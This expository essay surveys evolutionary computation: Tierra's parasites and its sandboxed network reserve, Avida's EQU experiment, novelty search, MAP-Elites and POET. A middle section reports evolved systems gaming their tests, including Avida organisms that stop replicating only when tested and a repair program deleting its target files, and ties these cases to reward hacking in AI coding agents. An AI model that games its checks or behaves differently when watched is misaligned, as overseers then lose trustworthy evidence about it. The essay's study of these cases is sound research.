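Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods, and parasites kept appearing among them without spreading. To test whether these programs were resistant, Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two of them. It reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite survived indefinitely with the original ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance. Ray tested 14 earlier parasites of the same length against the resistant hosts, and none could invade.

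Other hosts evolved a way to profit from parasites. Ray calls them hyperparasites, and the one he describes differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the ancestor's copy procedure, control returns to the parasite at the end. The hyperparasite's copy procedure instead sends the parasite's processor to the hyperparasite's own reproduction code. The hyperparasite also measures itself again after every copy, so the captured processor loads the hyperparasite's location and length and from then on copies the hyperparasite.

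Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved to be shorter by relying on their neighbours. One type, 61 instructions long, could reproduce only next to a similar program, because it jumped to a template at the end of the preceding program and ran from there into its own beginning. Programs of 27 instructions then got between these neighbours and captured the processors passing from one to the next.

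Ray says in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a longer account of the same work, that this sequence took about a billion executed instructions. He had not planned any of it, and he told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had no idea such different types would appear. Evolution continued even when he switched off mutation, because errors in the parasites' copying mixed pieces of different programs together and so created new variation.

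But this kind of parasitism was possible only because Ray had let programs execute each other's code. Avida gives each program a private memory by default, so a program there cannot run a neighbour's copy procedure.

Parasites also let more kinds of program coexist. With mutation switched off, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest lengths were left. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's own. This resembles a keystone species in ecology, which stops the strongest competitor from taking over.

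### Shorter programs and longer ones

When Ray set the slicer to favour small programs, the ancestor's descendants shrank in every run. The shortest that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions. It executed 146 instructions per copy, against the ancestor's 839, which made it 5.75 times as efficient. Other runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray continued them. These populations had evidently reached a design that small mutations could not improve, although a better one existed.

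The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, tests whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. Ray examined a program from the end of a run of 15 billion instructions and found that its loop copied three instructions before each test and jump. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop". The new loop used six processor cycles for each instruction copied, compared with the ancestor's ten. The program was only 36 instructions long, but its copying procedure was more complex than the ancestor's. Ray describes its code as clever but far more muddled than anything a human would normally write.

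In runs where size made no difference, programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. In one run where Ray favoured large programs, they grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Over several days, Ray's software collected more than 29,000 self-copying genotypes of over 300 different lengths.

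Longer or more varied programs are not necessarily more complex, since a genome can grow by adding instructions that do nothing. Russell Standish later measured the information content of Tierran programs and found no growth in complexity. In 1997 Bedau and colleagues applied their activity statistics to Evita, a system similar to Tierra, and concluded that systems of this type do not show the open-ended pattern found in the fossil record. The Evita result is weaker evidence about Tierra itself, because Evita's programs interact very little and cannot become parasites, whereas most of Tierra's new forms came from parasitism and defences against it.

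In 1991 Ray claimed that Tierra's evolution was open-ended and wrote that it seemed "rather easy to create life". He was more cautious in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995), where he admitted that on a single computer a much more complex program, which takes longer to copy, as Sayama's larger loops do, cannot beat a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to explain why novelty runs out in simulated evolution generally.

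### A reserve for digital organisms

Ray's solution was a bigger and less uniform world. He proposed that volunteers run Tierra on thousands of computers connected to the Internet, with programs able to travel between them. Each machine would give Tierra only the processor time its owner wasn't using, and there would be more of that at night. A program that could detect busy machines and move away from them would therefore have an advantage, and a simple fast copier would no longer necessarily win.

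Ray hoped to set off a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of multicellular animals, which he dated to about 600 million years ago. He thought the results might also be useful. He pointed out that people can breed poor corn into better corn but could never have bred algae into corn, because nobody who knew only algae would have thought of corn. He therefore wanted evolution to run without guidance and biologists to search the reserve for anything promising. Companies would breed what the biologists found, make it unable to reproduce, and sell it. He thought this could work for fuzzy tasks such as pattern recognition, where users can judge a program by its performance, but not for accounting software.

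Ray had worried from the beginning about the danger of programs that copy themselves, mutate and move around the Internet. Programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might turn into viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. When he visited Los Alamos, less than a year after the Internet worm of November 1988, Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he use a virtual machine instead. Ray gave the risk of creating viruses or worms as the most urgent reason for building Tierra as a virtual machine.

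His argument that the reserve would be safe had several parts:

- A Tierran program can run only on the virtual machine. To a real processor it is just data, as the contents of a spreadsheet are.
- It has no direct access to the network. The Tierra software carries all messages, and only between computers that have installed it.
- If a program specifies some other network address, the software substitutes the closest match among the participating machines, as Ray explains in *Network Tierra FAQ*.
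- The Tierra software itself does not copy itself, mutate or move.

Ray compared Tierra to an email program, which can safely carry messages from malicious people because the messages are only data. He also planned to limit how much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert known for helping catch the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project. Ray (1996) called the protection "absolute security".

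That claim was too strong. None of Tierra's instructions refers to the real computer's disk or to memory outside the simulation, so evolved programs should be unable to reach either, but only if the software carries out every instruction exactly as Ray intended. In May 1996 his team ran the network version on four machines with mutation switched on for the first time, and it soon crashed with segmentation violations, which an operating system reports when a program tries to use memory it has no right to. The mutants had executed new instructions in ways the hand-written ancestor never did, exposing faults in several of those instructions. The comparison with email has the same weakness, since the 1988 worm had spread partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program.

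The crash was far from an escape, and the programmers fixed the faults within about two weeks. To escape, a Tierran program would have to get past the virtual machine and also leave working code in the real computer's own language. This was very unlikely to happen by accident, partly because real machine code is brittle and, Ray thought, might not support much evolution at all.

The early tests also gave little sign of a Cambrian explosion. In June 1996 more than 90% of the programs that tried to move to another machine were lost on the way, and the population quickly evolved to stay where it was. The hand-written ancestor for these tests had one part that copied the program and another that compared conditions on different machines to choose where to send its offspring. In tests up to January 1997, this ancestor lost to simpler programs that chose a machine at random. Ray suspected that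 it was comparing too few machines, so he wrote a new one that could compare eight at a time, adding by hand the kind of complexity he had hoped would evolve.

### How Avida rewards logic

Avida rewards programs for doing more than copying themselves. A program earns extra processor time by reading in numbers, performing a logic operation on them and outputting the correct answer. Avida's virtual machine has the features that made Tierra's code tolerant of mutation, including a small instruction set (26 instructions in the experiment below) and jumps that use templates.

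In the 2003 paper *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study a problem that had worried Darwin. An organ like an eye is too complicated to appear in one step, so it must have evolved through many intermediate stages, most of which have left no trace. In Avida, the researchers could record every ancestor.

They rewarded nine operations on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one instruction in the language does any logic. This is "nand", which gives 0 if both bits are 1, and otherwise gives 1. All nine operations can be built from nands, and EQU needs at least five. With strings of four bits, X = 1100 and Y = 1010, it can be done like this:

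| Step | Operation | Result | Operation the result completes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y | 0111 | NAND | ×2 |
| 2 | X nand result 1 | 1011 | OR_N ("not X, or Y") | ×4 |
| 3 | Y nand result 1 | 1101 | OR_N with X and Y exchanged | none, if already paid |
| 4 | result 2 nand result 3 | 0110 | XOR ("different") | ×16 |
| 5 | result 4 nand result 4 | 1001 | EQU | ×32 |

Every intermediate result in this recipe comes from a rewarded operation, though a program is rewarded only for results it outputs. Evolved programs did not need to follow this recipe, but it shows why the simpler operations are useful steps towards EQU.

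Lenski and colleagues set each reward at 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands the operation needs. The rewards multiply, but a program can earn each only once in its life. A program that performs all nine operations therefore gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. Processor time is also proportional to program length, so longer programs are not at a disadvantage, as they are in Tierra when all programs get equally long turns.

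### The experiment

Each population started with 3,600 copies of the same hand-written ancestor, filling a grid. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and the other 35 were a repeated instruction that did nothing. It could not perform any of the nine operations, and no single mutation would have enabled it to perform even the simplest. Copying changed each instruction with probability 0.0025, and each copy also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Together, these rates give an average of 0.225 mutations per copy of the ancestor. An offspring replaced either its parent or one of the eight neighbouring programs. Each run was long enough for almost 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

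Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations with all nine rewards, and 23 of them evolved EQU. They then ran another 50 in which EQU was the only operation rewarded, and none evolved it. If the other rewards made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a billion. The second group failed despite producing more genotypes. Its populations averaged 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the first group, because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster.

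In another set of runs, the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, testing ten populations for each of the 36 possible removals. EQU evolved in at least one population in every case, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34%, compared with 46% when all nine operations were rewarded, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Populations needed some of the simpler rewards, but no particular one or pair was essential.

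The researchers examined one of the 23 successful populations in detail. They traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end, counting a step each time an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them left it unable to do so. The program also used 22 of those 35 for simpler operations.

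### Mutations that did harm first

Most of the 18 harmful mutations reduced fitness by less than 3%, and they may have survived simply because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same lineage. The mutation at step 110, however, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and reduced its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, and one of them produced the mutant that could perform EQU.

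Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation by reversing it in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary. The next mutation, which produced EQU, also removed the program's ability to perform AND. Counting only the rewards, the two mutations together divided the program's processor time by 2 and by 4 and multiplied it by 32, leaving it with four times as much as before.

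The researchers checked the step just before EQU in all 23 populations. It was harmful in five, and in three of those, reversing it removed EQU. A process that rejected every harmful change would have blocked the route those three populations took. In the other 20, EQU evolved without a necessary harmful mutation immediately beforehand. Earlier harmful mutations may also have mattered, but the researchers did not reverse those.

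In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one simpler operation, and in 20 it would have been harmful overall if EQU had not earned a reward. The routes to EQU took between 51 and 721 steps, although in principle 16 mutations to the ancestor would have been enough.

### How much of EQU did people design?

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler operations. They replied that, in evolutionary theory, complex features evolve from simpler ones that are already useful, so a test of the theory has to provide useful simpler ones. This is a good answer for Darwin's problem. The experiment shows that random mutation and selection can build a function that depends on dozens of instructions, if there are useful stages on the way.

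The Avida experiment is less convincing as evidence that evolution can manage without design. In the 50 populations where the researchers did not reward the simpler operations, EQU never appeared. They had also worked out how many nands each operation needed and gave larger rewards for the harder ones, whereas in nature nobody arranges for useful intermediate stages to exist. Avida's programs could also earn rewards in ways that did not serve the researchers' purpose, and in a separate experiment some evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

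But the researchers chose only which operations to reward, and evolution found the programs that performed them. The researchers wrote their own 19-instruction program for EQU, which they believe may be the shortest possible, and gave the populations no part of it. The evolved programs relied on between 17 and 43 instructions to perform EQU, with a median of 28. (The program counted at 17 had instructions that could substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time did not reveal all the ones it used.) Each of the eight simpler operations was missing from at least one of the programs that gave rise to EQU. An engineer with the same list of rewards would also have had little reason to break a working NAND as the last step before EQU.

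The list of rewards also limited how far the populations could evolve. It covered nine logic operations, which are all the operations on one or two inputs except the trivial one of repeating the input. Once a program performed all nine, it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently. In the population that the researchers examined in detail, the winning lineage reached this point by step 306 of 344.

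## Evolved creatures and circuits that exploited their tests

A computer can check an Avida program's answer to a logic problem exactly, but walking is harder to score. Someone who wants to breed creatures that walk has to measure something that usually goes with walking, such as speed, and a creature that gains speed in some other way will score just as well. Karl Sims encountered this problem when he bred simulated animals on a supercomputer, in work he published in 1994, and engineers who evolved electronic circuits encountered it soon afterwards.

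### Sims's creatures

Earlier experiments had evolved controllers for stick figures whose bodies people had designed. Sims evolved body and controller together, and his populations started from random genomes rather than a handwritten ancestor.

Each genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way connections. A node describes a rigid block, including its dimensions and the joint that attaches it to its parent block. A connection gives the position, angle and scale of a child block, and can mirror it. A node can also connect to itself, which repeats its block up to a set number of times, and several connections can lead to the same node. If a body node repeats four times and has two connections to a leg node, one of them mirrored, the software builds four body segments in a row, each with a symmetrical pair of legs. A single mutation to the leg node can then lengthen all eight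 legs.

The controller is part of the same graph. Each node contains a small network, so every leg has a copy of the leg controls. Sensors measure joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. Each "neuron" computes one of 23 functions, including sums, comparisons and oscillating waves. The network's outputs set the forces at the joints.

Sims wrote the physics by hand. On land, the simulator calculates gravity, friction and collisions. In water, it leaves out gravity and applies resistance to every moving surface.

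A population typically had 300 creatures. The best 60 survived each generation, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers leaving more. About 40% of offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined the graphs of two. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors. Sims used several scores:

- for swimming, the speed of the creature's centre of mass, with extra weight on the last part of the test so that a single push at the start earned little;
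- for walking, horizontal speed;
- for jumping, the greatest height above the ground of the creature's lowest part;
- for following a light, the average speed towards it over several trials.

He also held contests, in which two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. If their final distances from the cube were d₁ and d₂, the first creature's fitness was

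f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

and the second's was 2 − f₁. A creature that ended one unit from the cube, with its opponent three units away, scored 1.5 against 0.5. It could therefore gain by pushing the opponent away as well as by reaching the cube.

The swimmers evolved flippers, wagging tails and long snake-like bodies. Some contestants covered the cube, and others batted it aside with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs two species alternated in the lead as each evolved a counter to the other's strategy. But a single population often became uniform, and much of the variety came from starting new runs. Sims ran many evolutions of 50 to 100 generations and inspected the best creatures from each.

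### Falling instead of walking

Sims wanted locomotion and scored his creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, but a fall also moves a body along the ground. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report that his first land creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, some of them adding a somersault. Their paper, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collects first-hand accounts from people who ran such experiments.

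Suppose a rigid pole 4 metres tall pivots on its base and falls flat. Its centre moves 2 metres sideways, an average of 0.2 metres per second over the test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Every small increase in height raises the score, and the creature needs no limbs or controller.

Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before he measured its speed. He switched off friction and muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims presents a video that includes some of his creatures' unexpected ways of cheating as "bloopers".

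Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, had similar trouble with jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the evolved creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were motionless towers whose centres of gravity were already high. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and fell head first while its foot swung up. A score based on whichever block was lowest at each moment would have been low for this movement, because the head came down as the foot went up.

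### Speed from errors in the physics

Sims wanted swimmers that pushed against the water. He again scored them by speed, whether it came from their muscles or from a faulty calculation.

Sims's simulator moved everything forward in small time steps. At first it used the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. The resulting error is easiest to see in a part that swings like a weight on a spring. Each step multiplies the energy of the swing by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second and h is the length of a step in seconds. For a slow swing with ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by one part in 10,000 per step. For a swing 30 times as fast, it grows by 9% per step and roughly doubles in eight steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly and shot through the water on the added energy.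 Others knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

Sims's published system uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. Later simulators also had faults. One for soft-bodied robots saved computing time by taking longer time steps when a creature had fewer cells. Creatures evolved with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected a collision. The software then pushed the cells out, and these repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact and changed how the software chose the time step.

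### Playing dead in Avida

Charles Ofria wanted to study how programs in Avida evolve to withstand high mutation rates. Avida normally has no test that can remove programs, but faster replication would have confused his results, so he added one. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the run, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

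Ofria wanted to stop replication from speeding up in the main population, but his rule measured it only in a test environment. Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test however fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

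He then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one, which helped but did not solve the problem. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main population. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the run and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

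The software left alive the mutants that happened to halt in the test. No program needed to know that it was being tested, although the behavior looks like deception.

### Circuits that depended on the room

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes evolving circuits on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. He wanted a circuit that would hold its output at one voltage when the input was a 1 kHz tone and at another when it was 10 kHz. The circuit had no clock, and each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, much faster than the tones, which repeat every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond.

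Each circuit heard ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was

fitness = |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)| / 10

Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. With both constants at 1, populations got stuck on such circuits. He had also tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, but that failed because it didn't reward small improvements.

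The last visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations, with a population of 50. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for cells he could fix at a constant value without changing the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connected path to the output, and he suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The score didn't test whether the circuit worked on other chips or at other temperatures, although anyone who needed a tone detector would expect it to. Thompson had deliberately removed the usual design rules to see what the silicon could do, so for him the result was more a success than a cheat.

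Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a wider gap between score and purpose. Layzell wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. Random transistor networks almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation gave evolution nothing to start from. He therefore rewarded the strength of the output even if it was just noise. For circuits above 60 Hz, the score was

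fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k a constant. At or below 60 Hz, the score was just a.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified nearby computers' radio signals, which were steady enough to pass as oscillation during the two milliseconds of sampling. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while he was measuring them, because they used the oscilloscope as a path to ground. Some genuine oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

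### Why selection finds the gaps

Selection acts only on the score, so a creature that scores higher because of a fault in the test leaves more offspring, just as it would if it were better at the task. The creature doesn't have to detect the fault or aim at it. For example, the program-repair system GenProg scored candidate programs by comparing their output with target files, and one candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals, so the deletion gave it no advantage over them.

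Unintended solutions are also often easier for evolution to find. A tall creature can fall without the limbs and coordinated forces it would need to walk. The same difference appeared when Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers by a delicate balance between two sensors and two wheels, and only a tiny share of possible genomes produce it. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the light by spinning, which a far larger share of genomes can do.

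Evolution is also more likely to exploit a flawed test when it makes more attempts. Thompson's run evaluated about 250,000 circuits. If a test occasionally gives a false high score, a search of that size is likely to find one, and selection then copies the design that received it.

### Designs that are hard to explain

An engineer divides a circuit into parts with separate jobs and keeps each component within the range where its behaviour is simple. Selection favours neither practice, and Thompson's circuit had many feedback loops and no modules. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how their oscillators functioned. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected did not oscillate at all. They could not probe inside the programmable switches, which almost certainly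 affected how the oscillators worked.

Sims considered not having to understand the evolved controllers a benefit of artificial evolution. That is reasonable for an animated swimmer, but if people need to rely on a system they don't understand, test results are their only evidence. Ofria's organisms show how badly those results can mislead when the test has also been used for selection. Bird and Layzell note that constraining evolution would make the circuits easier to understand, but would sacrifice any benefits of unconventional designs.

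### Useful surprises and repaired scores

Unconventional designs can be better ones. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots handled high speeds and differences between individual robots better than the textbook design did. In another experiment, organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers expected them to take one step too many, but one lineage evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Peter Bentley evolved tables by scoring them for a flat top, stability and low weight, and someone built one that stayed in use for nearly two decades. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center notes that several algorithms had arrived at designs inventors had already patented. Bird and Layzell also valued the accidental radio because the circuit had acquired a sensor that nobody had specified.

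Experimenters usually fixed the faulty scores, and the populations then evolved something closer to what the experimenters wanted. This didn't always work. When William Punch used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point. His physicist collaborators corrected their energy model, got a result that violated a different physical law, and ended the collaboration.

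Lehman and colleagues chose surprising cases from 90 submissions, so the collection cannot show how often scores go wrong or how often repairs succeed. Someone also has to notice a fault before it can be repaired. Krcah's figures looked like a tenfold improvement until he watched the creatures, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their evolved solutions regularly.

They also connect these cases to reward hacking in AI. The problem persists in current systems, including coding agents that rewrite themselves.

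## Novelty search, MAP-Elites and POET

The creatures that fell over instead of walking exploited a badly chosen score. A score can also mislead evolution when it measures exactly what the experimenter wants, because the designs that score best early on may not have the descendants that solve the problem. Researchers call this deception. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate it with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer must first push the fingers together to get free. A search that scored attempts by the distance between the fingers would discard every attempt that started correctly.

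In Avida, Lenski and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding simpler logic operations that they knew were useful steps towards EQU. Lehman and Stanley argue that for more ambitious goals nobody knows these "stepping stones" in advance. They therefore tried a search that ignores the goal and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

### Novelty search

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The experimenter decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers, and the software keeps an archive of behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new behaviour x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

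ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. If ρ(x) is above a set threshold, x joins the archive.

Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze. The experimenter describes each one by the point where it stops, uses the squared distance between points, and sets k to 2. Earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). A new robot that stops at (1, 1) has squared distances of 2, 1 and 2 to those points, so its novelty is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5. Another that stops at (5, 5) has squared distances of 50, 41 and 34, so its novelty is 37.5. The second robot is much more likely to become a parent, even if the goal is in the opposite corner.

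Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search can do better than trying everything, even though there are endless ways to be different. First, many different genomes produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than genomes. Second, simple behaviours tend to come first, because they used NEAT, a method of evolving neural networks that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A two-legged robot, for example, soon runs out of new ways to fall over, and then can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

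### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. Each robot had six sensors for distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. They ran NEAT 40 times per maze with each of three scores: novelty, a random number, and a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal.

| Score | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
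|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | not given | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than picking parents at random. It succeeded three times, although a later passage in the paper says four. Novelty search needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded. In the medium maze, it also found simpler solutions, with networks averaging 25 connections, compared with 67 when closeness was rewarded.

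Novelty search also worked for teaching a two-legged robot to walk. Across 50 runs, the walkers it evolved travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance. Its best walker travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance travelled 6.8 metres.

These results depend somewhat on how the experimenter describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each maze robot's position 200 times instead of once, performance did not drop significantly. A description that distinguished only 16 areas of the hard maze made the search about three times slower, but the search still worked. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal did much more harm, and the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Under this description, two robots that stop equally far from the goal count as identical, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the right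 path.

Novelty search relied on the maze's walls to rule out most pointless new behaviors. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering to another spot outside. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2 of 100 runs.

Lehman and Stanley suggest defining open-endedness simply as the continual production of novelty, which they acknowledge drops the usual requirement that new traits be adaptive. By this definition, a maze robot could be open-ended by stopping at slightly different points forever, much like Channon's ever-longer strings. They admit that a human observer would not find this interesting, and leave the difference between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

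Later maze experiments support the main result. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding closeness to the goal never solved the hardest kind of maze. Novelty search did far better, as did surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports competitive results on Lehman and Stanley's mazes without any definition of novelty. The experimenter instead designs the environment and the objective, and new behaviour arises as a by-product of them.

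### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an algorithm that looks for the best candidate of every kind. The user picks a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The software divides the range of each feature into bands, which gives a grid of cells, and then does the following:

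1. It generates some random candidates, measures their features and performance, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy and finds the cell where the copy belongs.
4. If that cell is empty, or if the copy performs better than the occupant, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the software discards the copy.
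5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time.

For example, suppose the cell for robots 1.0 to 1.5 metres tall and weighing 10 to 20 kg contains a robot that walks at 0.8 metres per second. The software picks a robot from another cell, which is 0.9 metres tall, weighs 18 kg and walks at 1.1 metres per second. The mutated copy is 1.2 metres tall, weighs 16 kg and walks at 0.9 metres per second. It is slower than its parent, but it replaces the robot in the first cell because it is compared only with the robot in the cell for its own height and weight. If it had weighed 24 kg and the cell for that height and weight had been empty, it would have been kept at any speed.

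Slower robots that survive this way can become stepping stones to better ones. Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, using connection cost and modularity as the features of the grid. They traced the ancestors of four of the best networks and found that the lineages had often passed through many distant parts of the grid. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search that also rewards local performance. Its best networks also outperformed those of the conventional algorithm, which was designed only to find the best one. Mouret and Clune published this as an early draft and warned that they would redo the experiments, so the exact margins are uncertain.

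The features also let the user explore designs with a particular property without rewarding that property. In an earlier project with soft robots, Clune and others had tried many settings to evolve robots that used a stiff material resembling bone. They could have rewarded robots for having more bone, but the robots might then have evolved far too much of it. With bone content as a feature, MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot at every level of bone.

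Researchers have since used this kind of search to look for lifelike patterns in Lenia, a continuous form of cellular automaton. But the user fixes the search's grid in advance. Once every reachable cell in that grid has an occupant, the search can only replace occupants with better ones.

### POET

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both keep the environment fixed. A robot that can reach every part of a maze has nothing more to learn there, so an open-ended system also needs new problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs evolved problems together with their solutions in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). The problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker.

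An agent in POET is a neural network that controls the walker. It earns points for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and for effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. It has solved a course when it reaches the end with at least 230 points. Each course has its own agent, and the software runs as follows:

1. It starts with flat ground and an agent whose network has random weights.
2. In every iteration, it trains each agent a little on its own course.
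3. At intervals, it takes the courses whose agents score at least 200 and makes up to 512 mutated copies. A mutation might widen the gaps by 0.4 units or lower the stumps by 0.2.
4. It tries each new course with a copy of the agent from the parent course. If the agent scores below 50, the course is too hard for now, and if it scores above 300, the course is too easy. The software discards both.
5. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, using the same formula as novelty search with k = 5, but measuring distances between obstacle settings. Before it admits a course, it looks for a better agent among those on the other courses and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. When there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest leave.
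6. At intervals, it tries every agent on every other course, both as it is and after one training step. If a visiting agent beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

For the training in step 2, the software makes n = 512 copies of the network and alters the weights of each at random. If θ stands for the weights, copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. The copy scores Eᵢ, and the new weights are

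θ + α × (1 / nσ) × (E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ)

where α is the learning rate. The weights therefore move towards alterations that scored well.

Step 6 can help an agent in ways nobody would plan. In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to move in a crouch, almost kneeling. At iteration 400, the software added a copy of this course with small stumps, and the agent there kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the standing agent moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching agent. After 3,000 more iterations of training, the standing agent scored 349, while the crouching agent scored 309 after the same training without transfers.

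### Could direct training have done the same?

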